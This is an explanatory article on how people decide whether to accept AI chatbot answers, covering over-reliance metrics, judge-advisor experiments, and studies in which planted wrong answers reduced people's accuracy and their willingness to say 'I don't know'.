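# Deference to AI answers on hard questions, and whether users notice faulty reasoning

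## Accepting or rejecting a model's answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. People often ask them questions they could not settle themselves, such as what a symptom means or whether a contract clause would hold up in court. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people decide whether to accept these answers, and how often they notice that an answer is wrong.

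In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants fifteen minutes to rank fifteen items by their importance for survival on the Moon, with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to a wrong ranking and defend it with convincing false reasons. For example, it claimed that matches are crucial on the Moon because oxygen there is limited. Matches need oxygen to burn and the Moon has no air, so they are among the least useful items on the list. The researchers then measured how much the wrong advice hurt participants' rankings. Because they planted the errors, the experiment can't show how often models go wrong, only how people respond when they do.

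Reliance is the use of a model's answer, such as copying a chatbot's ranking, and an observer can record it. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. The two often occur together, but people can rely on an answer without trusting it, or trust a system without relying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use a system to save time or reduce their workload, so somebody with a deadline may hand in an answer they only half believe. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the reverse case in an experiment on charitable giving. Participants preferred a language model's advice to a human adviser's, but those advised by the model and those advised by a human did not differ in what they finally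 gave, and neither group differed from people who had received no advice. Surveys of whether people trust chatbots are therefore a poor substitute for records of what they do with the answers.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms depend only on whether the answer was correct, so accepting a wrong answer counts as over-reliance even if the person had good reason to accept it at the time.

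### Four outcomes and two rates

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. In the invented example below, a person asks a model 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 76 | 4 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 | 20 |
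| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the person rejects, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the person rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%.

The overall acceptance rate of 90% is weak evidence of how well people check answers, because the ten rejected answers could be right or wrong. The catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if all ten were right, to 50% with no false alarms, if all ten were wrong. A person who rejected one answer in ten at random, without reading any of them, would on average catch 2 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 8 of the 80 right ones.

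The acceptance rate can change even when the person does not. If the catch rate stays at 30% and the false alarm rate at 5%, but the new model is right only half the time, acceptance drops to 82.5%. The person checks exactly as before and now accepts 35 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 14, yet an onlooker might mistake the drop in acceptance for growing scepticism.

Accuracy is not a much better guide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and found that 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, more than reported any other measure. The person in the table makes the right call on 82 answers, accepting 76 correct ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer unread would make the right call on 80. A modest experiment could easily miss the two-point difference between a person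 who does some checking and one who does none.

The catch rate and the false alarm rate mean little without each other. A person who rejects every answer rejects all the wrong ones, for a catch rate of 100%, but also all the right ones, for a false alarm rate of 100%. A good checker has a large gap between the two rates. Sensitivity is based on this gap and measures how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general.

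Published studies often measure either the catch rate or the false alarm rate, but not both. Besides the Moon task, Liu and colleagues had participants summarise a scientific article with the chatbot's help and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They planted eleven errors in the material for the summary and twenty in the material for the trip, and measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished text. A participant who kept 70% of the errors had therefore caught 30%. But this score doesn't measure false alarms, so someone who rejected every suggestion, including the true ones, would be rated a perfectly careful user.

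### The judge-advisor experiment

The table doesn't distinguish relying on the chatbot from merely agreeing with it. If the person decided before opening the chat that matches belong near the top of the list, and the chatbot also puts them there, an observer who sees only the final ranking will count an acceptance, although the chatbot changed nothing. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs to know what the person thought beforehand.

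In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant acts as the judge. They answer a question, see an advisor's answer to the same question, and then answer again, free to keep their first answer or change it. Psychologists were using this design in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another, and researchers later replaced the human advisor with a machine.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used photographs of crowds. Participants guessed how many people were in a picture, saw a figure labelled either as the work of an algorithm or as the average guess of 5,000 other people, and guessed again with their first answer still in front of them. With numerical answers like these, the experimenter can measure how far each person moved. The measure is weight on advice:

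weight on advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Say a participant first guesses 400 people, sees advice of 1,000, and settles on 550. The participant has moved 150 out of a possible 600, so the weight on advice is 150 ÷ 600, or 0.25. A final answer of 400 would give a weight of 0, 700 would give 0.5, and 1,000 would give 1.

The formula's absolute values discard direction, so a participant who moved from 400 down to 250, away from the advice, would also score 0.25 instead of −0.25. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so Bogert and colleagues dropped such cases. A participant who agreed from the start gives no evidence about reliance.

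Whether a high weight is good also depends on the quality of the advice. People tend to revise only part of the way towards advice, a pattern that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes as egocentric discounting. In the first two crowd experiments, the advice was always the true number, so revising only part of the way left participants with a less accurate answer than the advice. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave the doubled figures less weight than the others, by about 0.11 when the label named a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it named an algorithm. Separate weights for good and bad advice provide some evidence about whether people check it, which an average over both would hide.

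When a question asks for a choice between options rather than a number, researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The paper also uses two finer measures that account for which answer was correct. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong.

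Relative self-reliance is in effect a catch rate limited to questions the person could already answer, and few really hard questions meet that condition. More often the person and the model are both wrong at first, and researchers disagree on how to score that case. Raees and Papangelis explain that the older convention counts it as over-reliance if the person's final answer is wrong, while the newer one excludes it because nobody can tell whether the person followed the model or made their own mistake. Two studies of hard questions could report quite different rates of over-reliance for this reason alone.

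Other experiments don't collect an answer before showing the advice. Participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. This is closer to ordinary use, where people seldom write down their own view before reading the model's. But experimenters can't see whether anyone changed their mind, so they can't measure weight on advice or switching. They have to estimate the effect of the advice by comparing these participants with people who answered without it. Another variant lets participants decide whether to ask for advice. Asking is then also a form of reliance, and the people who ask are probably less certain, which makes their acceptance rate hard to compare with that of a group who saw advice on every question.

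Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the answer-first design, in which participants commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and four used the single-answer design (some used both). Committing to an answer first makes people think about the question. Chatbot users don't have to do this, so answer-first experiments may well overstate how often everyday users catch a model's errors.

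### From cockpits to chatbots

Most of these ideas are older than chatbots. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley divided failures in the use of automation into misuse and disuse in 1997, the forerunners of over-reliance and under-reliance. Much of the early concern came from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recalls that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because people grew complacent, and that Skitka and colleagues blamed automated cues for making people less likely to look for other evidence. This tendency is called automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* explains that it produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. (The table above leaves out omissions because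 they involve no answer to reject.) Medicine took up the subject as computers began to read scans and heart traces. In a study cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable and they are busy with several tasks at the end of a shift. The size of such effects in practice is less clear. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that the accuracy of doctors reading scans fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but rates the evidence of harm as weak because it comes from single studies or ones with limited designs.

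It is harder to tell whether someone has accepted a chatbot's answer than whether they have accepted a cockpit alarm or a risk score. An alarm signals one kind of event, and the crew either acts on it or does not. The answer to the Moon question is a ranking with a reason for each item, so a person can accept a reason but not the ranking, or copy twelve places and change three. Ibrahim and colleagues add that influence builds up over many turns of a conversation, and that a chatbot's wording can shape how a person frames the problem before there is any recommendation to accept. A chatbot also covers many subjects, which makes its failures harder to learn. A radiologist who works with one mammography tool for a year can learn where it tends to fail, but someone who asks a chatbot about tax and then about a rash gets the same assured prose both times, with little to show that the second answer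 is less reliable. Unlike an alarm, a chatbot can also win people over with its manner and with plausible reasons. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. That finding is about trust, and the donation experiment is a reason not to assume that behaviour follows the same pattern.

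## Deference, and when it is a mistake

Deference means adopting the model's answer because the model gave it, without settling the question oneself. A participant in the Moon experiment would be deferring if they copied the chatbot's ranking because it came from the chatbot, but not if they copied it after working through the fifteen items and agreeing with it. Deference need not be careless. People defer to pharmacists and tax advisers, often after some thought about whether the adviser is any good, and most would do worse if they tried to work everything out alone.

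### Deference, delegation and surrender

Delegation is broader than deference, since a person can hand over work without relying on anyone else's judgment. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes delegating execution from delegating governance, which means deciding the goal, the standard for the work, when to stop and whether to accept the result. A shop owner who has a model draft twenty product descriptions and throws out eight has delegated the writing but kept the governance. If the owner also asks the model which eight to throw out, and follows its list without reading the descriptions, the owner is deferring to the model, even though it does no more of the writing than before.

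Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe cognitive offloading, which is older than AI, as using one's body or surroundings to reduce mental strain, for instance by tilting one's head to read a sideways page or saving passwords on a computer. Neither example requires a judgement about what is true. They use the term belief offloading when a person takes a belief from an AI system, acts on it and continues to hold it. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, gets the name of an expensive supermarket, keeps shopping there and slowly comes to identify with its clientele. An experiment that ends after a few questions can detect deference, but it can't show whether people keep the beliefs they took from the AI.

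Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for deferring to an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Someone who uses a calculator for one step of a problem has offloaded the arithmetic but is still solving the problem, whereas someone who surrenders lets the system solve the whole problem and treats the result as their own judgement. Shaw and Nave describe surrender as a mental process in which deliberation stops, but an experimenter who sees only the submitted answer has to infer that deliberation stopped.

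### The rule for reasonable deference

A person should accept the model's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own, given all the evidence they have. That evidence includes the answer itself, the reasons that come with it, the model's record on similar questions and what they already know about the subject.

Suppose a person would get 30 out of 100 questions right alone, and the model gets 80 right. Suppose also that the person cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Each answer then has an 80% chance of being right as far as the person can know, and replacing it with their own cuts that chance to 30%. If the person accepts a share *a* of the answers, picked without any insight into which are good, the share they get right is

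0.8*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.5*a*

This is highest when *a* is 1, so the best policy is to accept every answer. That yields 80 right answers and means accepting all 20 of the model's errors. Accepting only 80% of the answers, to match the model's hit rate, yields 70 right answers, though it may feel more prudent.

If the model is right on 80 of 100 questions, the person is right on 30, and they make their mistakes independently, the person does better to defer even when their own answer conflicts with the model's. The model is right and the person wrong on 56 questions (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), while the person is right and the model wrong on 6 (0.2 × 0.3 × 100). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about nine times out of ten.

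Even a real ability to spot errors may not be enough. The person in the earlier table rejected 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, which meant accepting 76 right answers and rejecting ten answers in all. If they replace those ten with their own, about three will be right, for a total of 79. They would have got 80 by accepting everything. With *m* for the model's accuracy and *h* for the person's, and mistakes still independent, acting on one's doubts pays only if

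catch rate ÷ false alarm rate > *m*(1 − *h*) ÷ [(1 − *m*)*h*]

With 80% and 30%, the right-hand side is about 9.3, and this person's ratio is only 6. For a person as accurate as the model, the right-hand side is 1, so any ability to tell good answers from bad is worth using. Someone who looked up the ten doubtful answers in a reliable reference book, instead of guessing, would end up with 86 correct answers.

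Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this reasoning in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the score from always following whichever of the human and the AI does better alone, which is the best anyone can do without case-by-case information. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, and makes the best use of that information. People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases.

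They also point out a contradiction in the usual way of scoring. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet when researchers count the errors, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they label over-reliance. In the example above, someone who rejects one answer in ten at random accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones, so they look mainly over-reliant. But they get 75 questions right, and without better information they can improve only by accepting more answers. A count of accepted errors therefore cannot show by itself that accepting them was a mistake.

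The rule depends on knowing how accurate the model is on similar questions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns against inferring broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task, and gives the example of people who rely on a companion chatbot in a mental health crisis.

The rule also concerns only whether the answer is right. A student who accepts a correct solution to a homework problem has followed the rule and may have learned nothing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them, and that calculators and spreadsheets had not reduced learning in this way.

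Finally, people can often suspend judgement, which means declining to answer because they don't know. Whether this is wise depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, and declining gains nothing, it is better to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The person in the example should therefore say "I don't know" when working alone, with a 30% chance of being right, but should answer once the model is available and the chance rises to 80%. If the model is good, then, people should say "I don't know" less often.

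### Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, a distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system, outside the head, that can support or replace the other two. They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, and 9,593 trials.

The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

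In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a GPT-4o chatbot embedded in the survey. Those with the chatbot could ignore it or ask it about anything. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both of these figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time (a false alarm rate of about 7%) and wrong advice 79.8% of the time (a catch rate of about 20%). Participants with the chatbot also reported higher confidence than those working alone (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more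 wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

The second experiment gave 485 people access to the chatbot on all puzzles but one, and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the chatbot, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 51.9% to 38.9%. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which probably explains part of both falls. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The limit seems to have hurt them mainly after they had rejected the advice. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject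 the wrong answer and find the right one (6.2% of cases), and more likely to reject it and give another wrong answer (13.8%).

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither money nor feedback. The catch rate was 42.3% with incentives and feedback and 20.0% without. The false alarm rate was also lower, at about 8% against 12%, so the participants with incentives and feedback were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Their improvement can't be attributed to the money or the feedback alone, because they received both. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and got 45.5% of puzzles right when the advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one puzzle without the chatbot.

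Two figures are cited for how often people followed wrong advice, about 80% and about 73%. Both count only puzzles on which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer and the participant opened the chat. The first, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment's laboratory sample. The second, 73.2%, pools all three experiments and the extra online sample, including participants given incentives and feedback, who followed wrong advice less often. In the rest of the pooled cases, participants rejected the advice and answered either correctly (19.7%) or incorrectly (7.1%).

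In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would have misled them, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles. The two figures above do not mean that four in five people believe whatever a chatbot says.

### From wrong answers to faulty reasoning

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* acknowledges that surrendering to an AI's answer is not inherently irrational. On a call with Shaw and Nave about the paper, the host, Teddy Downey, said it suggested people were "dumber and less human" when using AI. Nave was wary of the word "dumber", and replied that surrendering makes sense when the AI is right, as it often is, though people may lose skills over time (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). Still, many readers will conclude from these results, as Downey did, that people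 reason badly when they have a chatbot.

1. People who opened the chat usually adopted its wrong answers.
2. They could have found the errors with a little checking.
3. So they adopted the answers without really checking them.
4. A person who reasons well checks an answer when checking is easy.
5. So adopting the answers was a failure of reasoning.

The experiments establish the first premise. The second is plausible for these puzzles, since testing an answer is easier than finding one. Shaw said on the call that participants needed only a "little bit of verification". But people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so checking an answer was evidently harder for many of them than it seems.

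Giving the chatbot's wrong answer is weaker evidence that participants didn't check it than it seems, because that answer was always the tempting one that many people reach by themselves. A participant who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, settled on 10 cents, and then read "10 cents" in the chat would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before the chat, so they cannot identify these people.

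Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles on which it was available. Participants opened the chat in 52.8% of those cases, and advice they didn't read should have done no harm, so accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did open it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In those cases they followed the wrong answer about 80% of the time, so most of those who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway. The chatbot probably turned a right answer into a wrong one in about a quarter of the cases in which participants opened the chat, which is still a large harm.

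One objection to the premise that a good reasoner would have checked is that it is sensible to trust a usually reliable tool. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, and they could expect it to get short arithmetic puzzles right. If they thought it was right 95% of the time and knew that they got about half of such puzzles wrong, then by the rule they should have accepted its answers. Even the tampered chatbot was right about half the time, no worse than the 46% participants got right without it. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without it.

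This objection has force, but it does not excuse all deference to wrong answers. The rule refers to everything a person can see, and anyone who adds up the prices can see that the ball does not cost 10 cents. Whether the sum is worth doing depends on how often a person expects an error and how much an error would matter. Someone who expects one wrong answer in fifty, and earns nothing for finding it, has little reason to check. The participants with incentives and feedback had more reason, because they earned money for right answers and the feedback could show them that following the chatbot had led them to a wrong answer. They still followed wrong advice 58% of the time, which is the paper's best evidence of a real failure, although that figure includes early puzzles, which they answered before seeing much feedback.

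A separate objection is that participants had no real way to say "I don't know". The researchers scored each answer as right or wrong and did not measure whether people declined to answer. Someone who could not solve a puzzle and did not much trust the chatbot was still better off entering its answer than leaving a blank, so participants may have adopted answers they did not believe. The higher confidence ratings suggest that many people did believe them, but in the first two experiments participants gave a single rating for the whole test, so the ratings do not show which answers they doubted.

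### Film questions and "I don't know"

To meet both objections, an experiment would have to give people advice they should not accept and let them decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments, with a total of 3,132 participants.

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Language models learn largely from text, which seldom records such details, so they tend to invent them. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time, and never showed participants the model's name. Different replies described the figure on the pirate ship's bow in *Asterix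 and Obelix* as a boar's head, a crocodile or a wolf. Participants could decline any question. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspending judgement, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In the first experiment, participants with AI could ask the live model each question. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used three stored replies per question, and each participant saw one at random. From experiment 2 on, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table below gives their results in separate rows.

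| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b: stored replies | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2: confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
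| 3: reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: unrequested advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: unrequested advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With access to the model, people almost never answered "I don't know" in any experiment. They answered more questions but got fewer right. When there were no stakes, accuracy over experiments 2 to 4 was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

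Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 when they had no AI and 75.9 when they did. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Asking for ratings may also have changed behaviour, since people without AI declined to answer much less often in this experiment than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the question encouraged people to guess, and dropped it from the later experiments.

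Having money at stake made people with AI somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they consulted the model on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with money at stake, compared with 5.27 without. They also said "I don't know" more often and got more answers right, but still did far worse than people without AI. At the rates offered, the average participant with AI in that experiment stood to lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it. The researchers had predicted that money would do less to increase "I don't know" answers when people had access to AI, but none of the three experiments with stakes supported this. Money increased these answers by similar, small amounts with or without AI.

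In experiment 4, the advice appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. This matters because people who choose to consult a model may be those who trust it most. The results were nearly the same as before, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

Participants who saw unrequested advice and had nothing at stake got 7% of their answers right, about what they would have got by copying every reply. By the researchers' list of acceptable answers, one of the eighteen stored replies was right (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green) and another was arguably right (that the *Beckham* uniform is white with dark blue trim), so someone who copied every reply would average between 6% and 11% correct.

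These experiments largely settle the objection about "I don't know". Participants could decline to answer, which people without AI often did and people with AI almost never did. When money was at stake, participants lost money for a wrong answer but not for declining, so reluctance to leave a blank cannot explain the result.

They do less to settle the objection about reliable tools. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. The results were bad, but whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew at the time, and participants did not know that the model was nearly always wrong. They did not know which model it was and got no feedback. Someone who believed that the assistant was right 80% of the time should, by the rule, have taken its answer and stopped saying "I don't know",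 even with 10 cents at risk. The average confidence of about 75 suggests that many participants believed something close to this. If so, any mistake was in that belief rather than in the decision to answer.

The belief wasn't obviously foolish, either. The researchers also put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. The researchers chose a weaker model for the study to measure how people respond to bad advice rather than how often assistants give it. A participant used to one of the stronger models therefore had reason to expect better answers than they got. A more cautious participant might have reasoned that a chatbot's general knowledge of films doesn't extend to the colour of a turtle, but they would have needed to know something about how language models learn.

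Some of the results do count against the participants. People with AI got fewer questions right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps. Someone who clearly remembers the red and white uniforms has better evidence than the chatbot's claim that they were blue, and should keep their answer. It is unclear how many people were in that position. The researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "a cat" for an Egyptian woman's pet, and green, brown or blue for the turtle, all of which a person could guess without seeing the film. People without AI had low confidence, which suggests that many of their right answers were guesses, and it is not a failure of reasoning to give up a guess for a source that seems knowledgeable.

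In experiments 3 and 4, making a wrong answer cost 10 cents raised accuracy among people with AI from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%, although the advice stayed the same. It made no difference to accuracy among people without AI, so it did not help them remember the films. Some participants with AI must therefore have had reason to doubt the advice but not acted on it until money was at stake, which makes their deference harder to excuse. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. The evidence supports that for a minority of answers, but for the rest, participants may have had nothing better to go on than the model's reply.

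All six questions were of one kind, the stakes were small, and the researchers did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked elsewhere. Nobody has run the same experiment with a model that is usually right, or told participants how often the model errs. If people who knew that the model was nearly always wrong still stopped saying "I don't know", that would be strong evidence of a failure of reasoning. If they went back to saying it, the original result would look more like misplaced trust, which information about the model's accuracy could correct.

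## How difficulty changes willingness to accept

Participants in the film experiments realised that they did not remember the colour of a turtle, but could not tell that the model lacked this information too. Finding a question hard is a good reason to want help, but weak evidence that the available help is reliable.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Researchers often define difficulty by error rates. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of language-model support for people answering test questions, classed a question as easy if more than 60% of the test's reference population answered it correctly, and as difficult if fewer did. This measures difficulty for a population, and individuals may differ in which questions they find hard, as a retired chemist and a teenager might on the same test.

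Felt difficulty is how hard a question seems to the person answering it, which researchers usually infer from confidence ratings or response times. It is clearly linked to reliance. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports that people who were initially less sure of a decision were more likely to change it after seeing an AI's advice. Each additional point of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with a 0.49 percentage point lower chance of changing the decision. By that estimate, someone who started at 20 was about 29 percentage points more likely to change their decision than someone who started at 80.

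A question can feel easier or harder than it is. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants were more confident about the two questions they did best on. On the other questions, their confidence ratings matched their accuracy poorly, and the mismatch was clearest on the question they struggled with most.

Relative difficulty is how hard a question is for the person compared with how hard it is for the model. The rule for reasonable deference depends on it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

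| Question | Person is right | Model is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 99% | 99% | None |
| Which element has atomic number 41? | 5% | 98% | 93 points |
| How many steps led up to the first post office in Boise, Idaho? | 5% | 5% | None |

The person would feel equally lost on the element question and the post office question. Deferring to the model on the element would almost certainly replace a wrong answer with a right one. On the post office, the model's number is no more reliable than the person's own guess, so the sensible course is to suspend judgement or find a local historian. Yet the model may give both answers, "niobium" and "four steps", with equal confidence. Nearly all the film questions were like the post office question.

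A question can also be hard only for the model, such as where the person's office keeps its spare keys. Deferring to the model on such a question does harm, but people are unlikely to do it because they feel sure of the answer.

### Advice on hard questions

Psychologists studied how difficulty affects advice-taking well before chatbots. In two studies reported in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006, published in a journal in 2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore found that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to seek it out. Gino and Moore also found that people changed how they weighed advice as tasks got harder, even when they should not have.

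It may seem odd that difficulty could ever be irrelevant, but a simple model shows how. Suppose a person and an adviser both estimate a number, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *P* is the typical size of the person's errors and *A* the typical size of the adviser's, the most accurate blend of the two estimates uses

weight on advice = *P*² ÷ (*P*² + *A*²)

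If the person and the adviser are both typically off by 100, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 if a harder question doubles both their errors, but rises to 0.8 if the question doubles only the person's errors. People should therefore lean more on advice only when a question becomes harder for them than for the adviser.

Gino and Moore's finding is now in serious doubt. In a November 2024 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website on which Gino's co-authors describe where the data in their joint papers came from, Moore writes that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims". He believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and says he never had access to the raw data. The claim that people overweight advice on hard tasks needs better evidence than this paper.

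The crowd-picture experiments by Bogert and colleagues support part of the claim. Every participant saw five easy and five hard pictures of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two differed mainly in the number of people to count. Participants were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard pictures. Because error rates and felt difficulty rose together, the experiments cannot separate their effects.

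In the first experiment, weight on advice was 0.15 higher on hard pictures in the simplest analysis, and 0.08 higher in the analysis with the most statistical controls. The paper's title and abstract stress that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than reliance on other people. That effect is real but much smaller. On hard pictures, attributing the advice to an algorithm instead of a crowd's average added a further 0.036 to the weight in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third. Most of the extra reliance on hard pictures would have occurred whether the advice was attributed to an algorithm or a crowd.

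These findings don't show that people rely too much on advice when a task is hard. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, even when the picture was hard for participants, so relying on it more improved their answers.

The third experiment, which mixed true figures with doubled ones, is more worrying. For advice labelled as a crowd's, the analysis estimates that participants gave the true figures about 0.11 more weight than the doubled ones. It also estimates that this extra weight was 0.146 smaller on hard pictures, which is enough to eliminate it. Bogert and colleagues conclude only that people respond to difficulty and quality together. If the two estimates come from the same regression, as they appear to, participants could tell good advice from bad on the easy pictures but not on the hard ones. That would make sense, because a doubled figure is much easier to spot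 for a picture of 20 people than for one of 2,000.

Bogert and colleagues cite two earlier studies on algorithms whose results differ from theirs. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithmic advice, and Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues reply that they varied difficulty more strongly and precisely. The kind of task may also matter, since Abeliuk and colleagues studied forecasting. A future event that is hard for people to predict may be just as hard for an algorithm, in which case relying less on the algorithm could be wise.

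### The cost of checking

People may accept more answers on hard questions because they cannot tell which ones are wrong, or because checking takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues developed the second explanation in 2023 through experiments where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with the AI's suggestion and explanation against the benefit, and they rely on the AI less when checking its answer takes less effort than solving the task.

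Suppose a person expects one answer in ten to be wrong, and a wrong answer would cost them $20. If a check would reveal any error, it saves them $2 on average, so it is worth making only if it costs them less than $2 in time and effort. In general, a check pays if

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

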